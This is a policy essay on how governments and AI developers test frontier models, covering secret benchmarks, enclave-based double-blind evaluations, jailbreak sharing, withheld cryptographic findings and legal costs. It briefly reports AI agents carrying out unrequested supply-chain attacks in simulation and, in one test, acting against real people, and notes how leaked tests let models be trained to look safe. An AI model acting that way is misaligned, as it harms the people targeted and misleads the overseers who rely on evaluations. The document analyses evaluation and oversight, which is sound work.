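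In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) argues that a developer should be able to predict before training ends whether its model will be covered. Export controls have worked this way for decades, with public thresholds (such as encryption key length) and classified assessment methods. The AI equivalent might be the amount of computing used in training. De Mooy concedes that this is only a rough screen, because developers can train more efficiently or add abilities afterwards with little extra computing, and she would combine it with tests of dangerous capabilities.

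A public screen would help with planning, but a developer wouldn't learn from it what was wrong with its model. De Mooy therefore wants agencies to give developers written reasons, with narrow redactions, and let them appeal to another authority. The NSA now both sets the standard and applies it, so the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities, assess the models. Developers still wouldn't see the test, but someone outside the NSA could catch a mistake in it.

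### Why testers hide their questions

Testers have good reason to hide questions even from honest developers, because a model may learn the answers in training. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models. It also cites work showing that such leaks raise scores, especially in larger models.

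If a hacking test leaks, a model that has memorised the answers will look more dangerous than it is. A leaked test of safeguards is worse, because the developer can train the model to refuse those particular questions. The model will then look safe even if it answers every similar question. Hickok notes that keeping classified tests secret also stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

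DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built with CAISSI, depends on this kind of secrecy. Its makers keep the questions out of the data that developers use to train models. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The government chose chemistry as the subject.

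The benchmark, announced in October 2026, has 600 realistic questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts curated the questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. The answers, such as how to synthesise a protein, could serve a good or a bad purpose. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which averaged roughly 50% accuracy, and the best reached 67%. With 600 questions, chance alone could shift the best score by almost four points either way, so small differences between models mean little, and accuracy does not directly measure uplift.

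Scale's finding about refusals is more useful to developers. Models answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dual-use. Researchers expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. A developer could start training its model to weigh risk against benefit without seeing any of the questions. The developer would need to see at least some of them to check whether it agreed with the experts about which answers were dangerous.

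### What a developer needs to make a repair

An engineer usually has to reproduce a flaw before fixing it, which requires the prompt, the model's version and settings, and any tools the model could use. After changing the classifier or the model, the engineer runs the attack again and tries harmless prompts to make sure the change hasn't blocked them. Within one business day, OpenAI repaired the flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent. It probably could not have done so if CAISI had reported only that an attack existed.

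Testers can meet part of this need by writing two sets of questions using the same method. They give the developer one set to work with and keep the other to check the repair. If the model improves only on the set the developer has seen, the developer has fixed those examples but not the underlying weakness. This approach takes testers more work, and it fails when even one example would reveal a secret, as may be true of some of the NSA's hacking tasks. An engineer with a security clearance might then have to work on the repair inside a government facility.

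### Running a secret test on a secret model

Testers normally have to give the model their questions, even if they show them to nobody. If Scale used the developers' ordinary online services for DualChem, all 600 questions passed through the developers' computers. A contract can forbid a developer to keep the questions, but the tester has to trust the developer to comply and to avoid accidents. The developer could instead give the tester a copy of the model, but that would put the developer's most valuable property at risk. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly.

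A secure enclave may solve this problem. It is a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues explain the idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both inspect a simple program, send their balances to an enclave running it, and get back only the name of the richer one. Testing an AI model takes more steps:

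1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them rents a machine with an enclave from a cloud provider. Whoever rents it can switch it off but has no other special control. Its software has no screen, keyboard or remote login.
2. The machine computes a fingerprint of each layer of its software. It signs these with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects.
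3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both through encrypted connections. They also upload the code that runs the model and the code that runs the test.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can hide parts that contain trade secrets, provided that a program confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
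5. Once both sides approve, the machine runs the test, sends the result to whichever side they agreed should have it, and shuts down. The temporary key that protected the memory disappears.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops the software for this, tried an early version with UK AISI and Anthropic in 2024. According to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, both sides used stand-ins for their secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and UK AISI supplied five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took only 71 seconds, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. The pilot showed that two organisations could complete the procedure together, but it did not protect any real secrets, as OpenMined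 later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes two tests that Google DeepMind and its partners ran in 2026 on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in which the testers never saw the model's weights and Google saw neither the questions nor the answers. AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI systems, used questions that no model had ever processed, from a benchmark by the engineering consortium MLCommons, on subjects including weapons, cyber attacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own secret questions about harmful content in Singapore. The partners' technical report gives no scores, so the pilots provide evidence about the method but not about Gemini's safety.

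### What protected hardware cannot do

The Gemini tests fell short of the full design. The model relies on proprietary code that Google's engineers found too hard to replace for the project, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all of the code or check all of it against an approved list. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild every part of the software to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what was running.

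An enclave protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together against them. In the 2024 pilot the cloud provider was Microsoft, which had no model in the test. In 2026 it was Google, whose model AVERI was examining, so AVERI had to put more trust in the developer.

Ordinary programming mistakes can also defeat the hardware's protections. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's AI system, which uses similar protections, and found 28 issues, eight of them severe. In one, according to the firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the system loaded some configuration files after taking its fingerprint, so a malicious insider could have made it run harmful code without changing the fingerprint.

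Nobody has shown that the method works for the largest models either. The Gemini tests used one graphics chip, but the largest models need many, and the timing of traffic between chips might reveal something about the model. Hacking agents would probably be even harder to test, because they need the internet or a large simulated network, and an enclave protects secrets by strictly limiting what can leave it.

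A blind test also makes problems harder to fix, because the developer doesn't learn which questions the model failed. The hardware can prove which software ran, but not that the questions were good or that customers will later get the same model.

Testing AI models for nuclear risks might benefit most from this method. The two sides could agree that only the agency receives the model's answers, so the company would never see a classified answer. But the agency would have to let a chip decrypt classified questions, perhaps in a commercial data centre, and neither pilot tried this. NIST now has an agreement with OpenMined to use its software in research on secure evaluations.

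### Sharing findings among rival developers

A jailbreak that government testers find in one company's model may also work on its rivals' models. Rivals can already warn each other privately through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

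Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. A company that learns of a new jailbreak can add it to its tests or create synthetic training data to fix the weakness, but it can't use the information to win a rival's customers. Lawyers designed the arrangement to comply with competition law. Members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and details of security flaws, according to *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum's progress update of February 2026. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements but doesn't describe any specific fix, so outsiders can't judge how much the sharing has achieved.

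Governments are not yet part of the Forum's information sharing. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to include them. If CAISI finds a jailbreak in one member's model, the other members hear about it only if that company or CAISI tells them. A company may hesitate to tell competitors about a weakness in its own product, although it benefits when they disclose theirs. xAI has a testing agreement with CAISI but was not a Forum member in June 2026, so it could miss the warning. The Forum plans to try sharing information with developers outside its membership.

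CAISI could directly warn every developer about a serious jailbreak found in one company's model. It would have to remove anything that revealed that company's trade secrets. Hiding the company's name would be harder. Rivals could often guess it, because only five major developers have testing agreements. If the finding was classified, each developer would also need someone with a security clearance to receive it.

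Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones. He also asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under competition and export-control law, and on when information they volunteer to an agency might become public. The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report or exposes them to penalties. That worry is reasonable for early warnings between engineers, but it also suits the companies, because it supports keeping regulators out of discussions about their models' worst problems.

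## What the public is told

Most of the exchanges described so far happen in private, between a government body and a company or between rival companies. But others also have a stake in them, such as a hospital choosing software, a bank that a new model could help someone attack, or a member of Congress voting on the testing centre's budget. Officials can withhold a test's questions, its results, or the rules under which they test, and a good reason for withholding the questions may not justify withholding the rules.

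Secrecy is easiest to defend for test questions, because published questions can leak into training data and may help an attacker. The best argument for publishing them is that outsiders find mistakes the test's writers are likely to miss, such as a wrong answer in a chemistry test. Testers can get much of this benefit by publishing their method and a few harmless examples, and by letting some outside experts check the rest in confidence.

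Deciding whether to publish results is harder. If an agency announced that one model on sale was far better than its rivals at breaking into water plants, criminals would know which one to try. A hasty result may also be wrong, and publishing it could be expensive for a company like Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026. But defenders need to know how strong attacks are becoming. UK AISI's results on Zero Energy, its simulated company network, gave Britain's National Cyber Security Centre a basis for advising organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours.

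Without official results, the public also hears only the company's account of the testing. CAISI's reported opinion that Anthropic's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong" reached the public through Anthropic.

### The halt in CAISI's reports

In June 2026, about a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of these officials. White House officials had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies.

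Officials finished the new testing framework at the start of August, so the work of writing it does not explain their silence after that. That month Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. On 8 November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre, by then called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director. Two former officials said that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

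The halt has had at least one exception. In July, CAISI and UK AISI published their unflattering joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. In October, NIST helped publish the voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents. The American government can evidently still publish advice and a test of a foreign model, while its assessments of American models stay private. One assessment is too few to show a policy, and UK AISI might have published that one anyway. But if officials do choose what to publish this way, the public will get a flattering picture of American models.

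ABC News compared AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set standards. The comparison is a good argument for publishing scores but not for publishing everything. A full account of a successful jailbreak would help people repeat it, whereas a crash report doesn't help anyone cause a crash.

### What Britain publishes

UK AISI tests some of the same models and shows that an agency can publish scores without the dangerous details. In 2026 it reported how often GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks in simulation, and how long the model's successor needed to take control of Zero Energy. It also disclosed the accident in which agents in its own test acted against real people and organisations. A company can use the 29.2% figure for supply-chain attacks to judge how closely to supervise such an agent,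 but nobody could use it to carry out an attack.

Developers publish some of UK AISI's findings in their own safety documents. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none from CAISI. These 2026 documents don't show whether CAISI found nothing worth listing or its findings stayed private. CAISI may have found less because its budget is much smaller, about an eighth of UK AISI's according to ABC News and a little over a sixth according to Transformer. But it has been able to find serious flaws, as OpenAI showed when it publicly described CAISI's 2025 attack on ChatGPT Agent.

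UK AISI needs developers' consent for early access, which gives it a reason not to embarrass them, and outsiders don't know which results it has withheld. Medical researchers partly address the problem of withheld results by entering clinical trials in a public register before they know the results, so that others can notice when a result never appears. A testing agency could similarly list each evaluation when it starts, and later either publish the result or say that it is withholding it. If an unreleased model's existence is confidential, the agency could wait to list the evaluation until the model is released.

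### The unpublished framework

The rules of joint testing cover who takes part, what a company must hand over, how long a review lasts and who gets early access to a model. Publishing them would not normally help anyone build a weapon. The best argument for keeping some of them secret is that companies could game a precise threshold, and adversaries could learn from it which attacks the government fears. The argument for publishing the rest is that favouritism is very hard to detect when the rules are secret. If the government reviewed one company's model in two days and its rival's in 30, outsiders would need to know the rules to tell whether that was normal.

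On 3 August 2026 the White House said its voluntary framework was finished but didn't release the text. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so three of the largest developers knew more about the rules than smaller competitors did. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reported that a White House spokesperson said the government would not broadcast material to everyone just because it was unclassified. The text was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it on 10 September.

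By then the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, had sued four federal bodies for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. Allen (2026) argues on its behalf in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration now decides whose models reach the market and who may use them. Taken literally, this claim goes further than the executive order, which calls the framework voluntary and does not authorise licensing. But outsiders cannot check how voluntary the framework is without reading it.

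The government replied on 30 October. It refused to release any of the documents, although it had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) went through the accompanying index, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages:

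- A seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government cites national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privileges that protect internal advice and communications with the president.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, which the government treats as the record of its legal authority. It claims the same privileges here.
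- 46 pages of correspondence with AI developers, dated 25 June to 17 September, naming the "trusted partners" whom the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The government says it derived these names from companies' confidential customer lists.

The case for withholding the correspondence is fairly strong. Attackers could use a published list to learn which organisations already had a powerful hacking model to find their own flaws, and so which probably didn't. The government could still publish its criteria for choosing partners and the number approved. Officials were clearing partners more than five weeks before the date on the framework, so companies were taking part before the government had finished the rules.

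The case for withholding the framework is much weaker. The national security exemption covers only information that the government has properly classified, and the framework was reportedly unclassified in August. Officials may have classified it since, or the earlier description may have been imprecise. Even if it is classified, agencies normally black out the secret passages and release the rest. The government says it can't reasonably separate out any part for release. That is hard to believe, because the framework is seven pages long and presumably repeats some of what the public order already contains, such as the 30-day limit. Courts also tend to reject the privilege for internal advice when an agency uses it to hide a policy it has adopted, although the privilege for presidential communications is broader. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims.

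Congress can't easily supply the missing information. Hickok points out that the executive order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. A summary or an audit could show how many models the NSA had reviewed, how long the reviews took and whether any developer had objected, without revealing any test questions.

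### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

Withholding a result is much easier to justify when the result is a method of attack. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models.

Encryption on the internet usually depends on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. For example, a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers instantly, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. A weakness in the mathematics is a shortcut in the hard direction, and its importance depends on how much work remains. If the best known attack on a system takes 2¹²⁸ steps, a thousand computers each doing a trillion steps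 a second would need about ten million billion years. A shortcut that reduced the work to 2¹⁰⁰ steps would excite mathematicians, but the attackers would still need 40 million years. At 2⁷⁰ steps, they would need two weeks.

The companies haven't said where on this scale their findings lie. They said only that the weaknesses had always existed, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. (Post-quantum cryptography is designed to resist quantum computers, which are still under development and could break much of today's encryption.) The companies had reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they found the weaknesses. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone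 develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

A few days earlier, on 30 November, Anthropic had published another discovery, a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which underlies two of the American post-quantum standards. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the company showed the work to the government and a group of outside cryptographers before releasing it. It said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems, so publication gave attackers nothing they could use and let other mathematicians look for errors. The withheld findings concern cryptography now in use, and outsiders have not had the same chance to check them.

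### Two warnings on the same day

The public first heard of the withheld findings from the government. On 2 December the NSA warned that the companies' discoveries, alongside quantum computing, presented a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, NSA officials issued a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, saying that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* quoted both statements.

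Both statements can be true. A threat that will probably become practical in five years can be significant without being immediate, and a threat can be immediate for a few valuable targets without being widespread. The audiences also differed, since the NSA was telling operators of military and intelligence networks to replace equipment, while the joint statement was for everyone. But a hospital manager who read both could reasonably have concluded either that she had to act that week or that she could wait for next year's budget.

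That evening OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and five other large technology companies backed the government's call to upgrade. Matthew Prince, head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing, that it was "a big deal" and that he couldn't yet give all the details, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. By the next day, experts quoted in Geller's (2026) *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* said they had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

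Some of the confusion was avoidable. A US official told Hindustan Times that the NSA's warning did not concern Anthropic's lattice research, but Matishak and Martin found the connection unclear, and MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* presented the warning as following from that research. The difference matters to anyone deciding what to install, because the lattice research raised doubts about the new standards, while the withheld findings are a reason to adopt them faster. OpenAI and Anthropic cleared this up in one sentence three days later. The agencies could have included that sentence on 2 December without revealing anything about the method.

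### Why a patch is not enough

Security researchers handle ordinary software flaws through an established practice called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker privately and usually sets a deadline, often 90 days, to keep the maker from ignoring the problem indefinitely. The maker writes a patch, and the two publish the flaw and the patch together so that users learn of the danger when they can act on it.

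No single manufacturer can fix a weakness in a mathematical method. Thousands of products may use the method, and their owners have to replace it. According to MeriTalk, the NSA is asking operators of sensitive government networks to find every place they use the old methods, write the new ones into contracts, and plan to replace hardware where necessary. Some equipment checks its own software with a method that nobody can change after purchase. A presidential order of June 2026 had already set deadlines of 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for digital signatures in the government's most important systems, and gave agencies until 2035 to finish. OpenAI and Anthropic know exactly what is wrong and have strong reasons to hurry, yet they expect their own migration to run into the first half of 2027.

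Replacing the encryption method also does not protect data that somebody has already copied. An intelligence service can record encrypted messages today and read them once it can break the encryption, and the NSA says adversaries are collecting such data now. The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a useful test for this risk. If data must stay secret for *x* years, migration takes *y* years, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in *z* years, some of the data will be exposed if *x* + *y* is greater than *z*. A clinic that must protect its patients' records for 30 years and needs four years to migrate is already too late if a practical attack is 20 years away.

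The test also helps explain why the companies and the government warned the public but withheld the method. A warning should reduce *y*, because people hurry. Publishing the method would reduce *z*, because attackers could use it or build on it. Warning people without publishing the method seems the best available choice, but it has two drawbacks. A vague warning persuades fewer people to spend money. Rivals also learn from it that there is something to find, and the NSA's guidance may show them where to look. The agency told operators to remove several cryptographic methods, including some widely used to secure websites, sign software and run cryptocurrencies. According to Matishak and Martin, the guidance does not say that any of them is broken.

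### Who is exposed in the meantime

People who learn of a flaw before the public does can protect themselves first. Cloudflare had some early information, and its customers may benefit. A small bank or a foreign hospital had to wait for the announcement, and it still can't tell which of its systems to replace first. In their statement, the companies mention no foreign government among those they told, although people everywhere rely on the same mathematics for protection.

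The secret may also leak. After break-ins at several AI companies, CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* noted that thieves might steal any code-breaking methods the developers discover. The NSA has also lost secrets. It once kept quiet about a flaw in Microsoft Windows so that it could use it, and in 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. Criminals used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals in Britain. Many organisations hadn't installed the patch Microsoft had issued two months before the attack, but there would be no patch at all for a leaked method of breaking encryption.

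Others may make the same discovery without stealing anything. Suppose five other groups each have an independent 10% chance per year of finding the weakness. The chance that none of them finds it in four years is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The real numbers are unknown, but two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that the numbers are not tiny. OpenAI and Anthropic similarly wrote that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Secrecy can therefore allow some time for migration, but it is a poor long-term defence.

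### Reporting a flaw to a code-breaking agency

A weakness that endangers an American hospital may also let the NSA read a hostile government's messages, so the agency has one reason to tell everyone and another to tell nobody. The government has a procedure for choosing between them, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the agencies' competing interests. The White House set it out in a public charter in 2017:

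1. An agency that learns of a new flaw, unknown to the public, submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies on a review board, which include the CIA and the Departments of Commerce, Homeland Security and the Treasury. Agencies with an interest have five working days to agree or object.
3. The agencies weigh how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and whether users would install a patch. Against this they set what intelligence or police work the flaw makes possible. They also consider the damage to American companies and foreign relations if people learned that the government had known.
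4. If the agencies can't agree, the board votes, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the maker, within seven working days if possible. If it is to keep the flaw secret, the board looks at it again each year.

This procedure fits the December findings badly because it ends with a message to a maker, and in this case there is no maker to notify. Under the charter, flaws in cryptography that the NSA has certified or approved go first to the NSA, which submits them to the board. Agreements with private companies can also limit what the government discloses. The companies' statement doesn't mention the process, so the public doesn't know whether the board considered these findings.

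The process also binds only the government. A company that discovers a weakness using its own model can normally publish it whatever the board decides, and that freedom may be the public's best protection against an agency that would rather keep the weakness secret. That protection is limited when the company depends on the government's goodwill. Anthropic, for example, was consulting a government that had imposed export controls on two of the company's models earlier in the year.

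There are historical reasons for both trust and suspicion. In the 1970s, IBM and the NSA both knew of a powerful method for attacking ciphers, differential cryptanalysis, and IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard to resist it. They kept the method secret until academics rediscovered it around 1990. This made users of the standard safer, but the designers of other ciphers didn't know what to guard against. In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had put a back door into a random-number generator that NIST had adopted as a standard. NIST later withdrew it. At the time, ordinary users could not have told whether the agency was strengthening a standard or weakening it.

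The NSA's conduct in December counts in its favour, because once a foreign system moves to the new standards, the agency can no longer hope to read it using these weaknesses. But the agency would still gain something from keeping the method secret. If it has recorded old foreign messages, migration won't protect them, and their owners don't know which ones to worry about.

The companies and agencies could allow more checking without publishing an attack. The outside cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice research could examine the withheld findings in confidence and say publicly whether they agree that there is no immediate and widespread threat. The companies could also publish a digital fingerprint of their written findings now and the text itself after most users have migrated. Anyone could then confirm that the text hadn't changed and that the companies already had those findings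 in December. The review would add some risk of a leak because a few more people would know the findings, but the fingerprint would reveal nothing about the method.

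## What sharing costs a company

When OpenAI and Anthropic told the government about weaknesses in encryption, they gave away little that a competitor could sell. Sharing an unreleased model is a bigger commercial risk. The company's trade secrets may leak, the model's release may be delayed, and someone may later use the test results to sue the company. If the company also compares results with its rivals, it must comply with competition law.

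### Trade secrets

Evaluators can learn commercially valuable information without copying a model's weights. Another company can train a cheaper model to imitate a strong model's answers, a practice called distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have pooled information about Chinese competitors that try it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). An evaluator with access to a reduced-safeguard model and its raw reasoning has better material for distillation than any customer. Conversations with engineers may also reveal a release date, the cost of a training run, or a promising method that failed. Knowing about the failed method could save a rival months of work.

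Some agencies rely on contractors, whose security varies. Nextgov/FCW reported that the FBI removed an Accenture contractor in October 2026 after a missed security patch led to a breach. An evaluator who takes a job with a rival can also remember which of the first company's ideas failed, even while keeping every promise of confidentiality.

The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that companies give them. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use by ruling that a company doesn't have to prove disclosure would harm its competitive position, at least if it normally keeps the information private and the government has promised to do the same. The exemption fits a company's design documents well but an agency's own test results less well, because the company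 didn't supply them. The agency can still black out passages in the results that would reveal what the company did supply.

Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without legal authority faces up to a year in prison and loses their job. But the Act does not cover most contractors' staff. Prosecutors would have to charge them under other laws on trade-secret theft, which require proof of intent. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that companies can't sue under the Act.

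A company may have a better chance of getting money from the government. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets after explicitly promising to keep them confidential. The wording of the promise therefore matters a great deal, but Executive Order 14409 left it to be settled later. In a client briefing, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins predicted that limits on access to model weights would weigh heavily in many developers' decisions about whether to take part. The White House has finished its framework but not published it, so developers who haven't seen the text can't check whether it contains those limits.

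### A month out of a seven-week lead

Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that between February 2024 and June 2026 the median time a model spent at the top of its index of AI capabilities was about seven weeks. A full 30-day government review would take up about 60% of that time.

Suppose a company could release the leading model on 1 March and a rival will overtake it on 19 April, 49 days later. If the company waits 30 days for the government, it releases on 31 March and leads for only 19 days. If its lead would have lasted less than 30 days without the wait, the company would never lead.

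That calculation assumes that the model is ready for release and only the review is holding it up. In practice the company has to test the model too. If its own final tests take 21 days and the government starts on the same day, the review adds only nine days, or 18% of the lead. If the company needs a month anyway, the review adds nothing. If the company changes the model after testing starts, the company and the government may need a few days at the end to check the changes. A serious finding could also hold up the release, but then the flaw causes the delay, and the company would probably rather learn of it before release than after.

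How much a company loses by waiting also depends on whether its rivals wait. If the rival in the example also has to wait 30 days, it releases on 19 May, and the first company keeps its full 49-day lead. A wait that applies to everyone delays customers' access but doesn't shorten anyone's lead, whereas companies that agree to a voluntary wait are put at a disadvantage. At least for a company that would volunteer anyway, this is a good commercial argument for making the review compulsory.

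The delay could grow because the order sets no limit on how long trusted partners may have the model before the public release, and because the company needs staff who can handle a classified evaluation. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advised developers to arrange security clearances in advance, since a company that waits until its model is finished could lose far more than a month. They also warned that companies that don't take part may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

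### Evidence against the company

If a test reveals a danger and the company releases the model anyway, the results can hurt the company in court. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a California jury learned that Ford's own crash tests had shown the danger of the Pinto's fuel tank in rear collisions. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. An appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981.

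Suppose an AI company's testers find that in 3 of 100 attempts, a model gives working instructions for sabotaging an industrial controller. The company adds a classifier, decides that the remaining risk is small and releases the model. A year later somebody gets past the classifier and uses the model's instructions to shut down a water plant. The victims' lawyers will ask for the test report, and the company can't argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. Without the test, the lawyers would have had to hire experts to argue about what it would have found. Joint testing weakens the company's position further, because a government agency also holds a dated copy of the result.

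Some lawyers may therefore advise a company not to look too hard for dangers, but that advice is risky. American courts generally consider what a manufacturer should have known as well as what it did know. As more developers accept government tests, a company that refused one will find it harder to claim that it took reasonable care. A record of finding and fixing a danger also helps a company's defence. The incentive not to look is strongest for dangers that would be expensive to fix and that few other developers test for.

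US law protects companies against a narrower risk. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to tell each other and the government about cyber attacks. Its *Protection from liability* section in the U.S. Code bars lawsuits against a company for sharing or receiving technical details of a threat in the way the act allows. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the act also creates no duty to warn others or to act on what a company receives. Companies can still be sued over the products they release.

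Executive Order 14409 does not fill this gap. Latham & Watkins pointed out that it doesn't stop the government from later using companies' submissions to the new vulnerability clearinghouse in enforcement actions. The order also prioritizes prosecuting people who use AI agents to break into computers, so a company whose agent has done so may want legal advice before reporting the incident.

### Whether passing a test should be a defence

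Governments could encourage companies to look for dangers by letting them use a passed government test as a defence in court. American law already does this for some products. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over the safety of medical devices that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's full review. Supporters of such a rule for AI could argue that a company has done what society can reasonably expect if it gave the government everything it asked for and fixed what the government found. A company has less reason to volunteer for testing if a jury can still punish it for the remaining risk.

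The case against a full defence from lawsuits is stronger at present. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent an average of 1,200 hours on each full review of a device and could refuse approval, whereas American AI testers can't refuse a release under the voluntary arrangements. The classified benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, and Britain's testers won't call any model safe. A full defence would also leave the victims of a missed danger with nobody to sue, and would put more pressure on a small testing agency to pass models. Even approval by a powerful regulator doesn't always protect a company. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a drug's warning label that the FDA had approved, partly because the manufacturer knows more about its drug than the FDA does.

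Courts could instead treat a passed test as evidence of reasonable care that a jury may accept or reject, which is how American courts usually treat compliance with safety regulations. Congress could also borrow a condition from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which protects military contractors that build equipment to the government's specifications. Contractors get this protection only if they warned the government about the dangers they knew of. A similar rule would give an AI company a reason to disclose its worst results, because it would lose its protection if it hid them.

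### What rivals may tell each other

Competition law is mainly a problem when rival companies share their findings or agree to wait. A company that gives its model to the government makes no agreement with a competitor.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Exchanging a technical description of a jailbreak usually doesn't restrain trade, and antitrust enforcers have said the same about sharing cyber threat information since 2014. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that their 2014 policy statement covers technical data such as attack signatures, as distinct from prices, customers or strategic plans. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate safety and security work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. OpenAI takes the same view of its safety talks with Anthropic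 and Google, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

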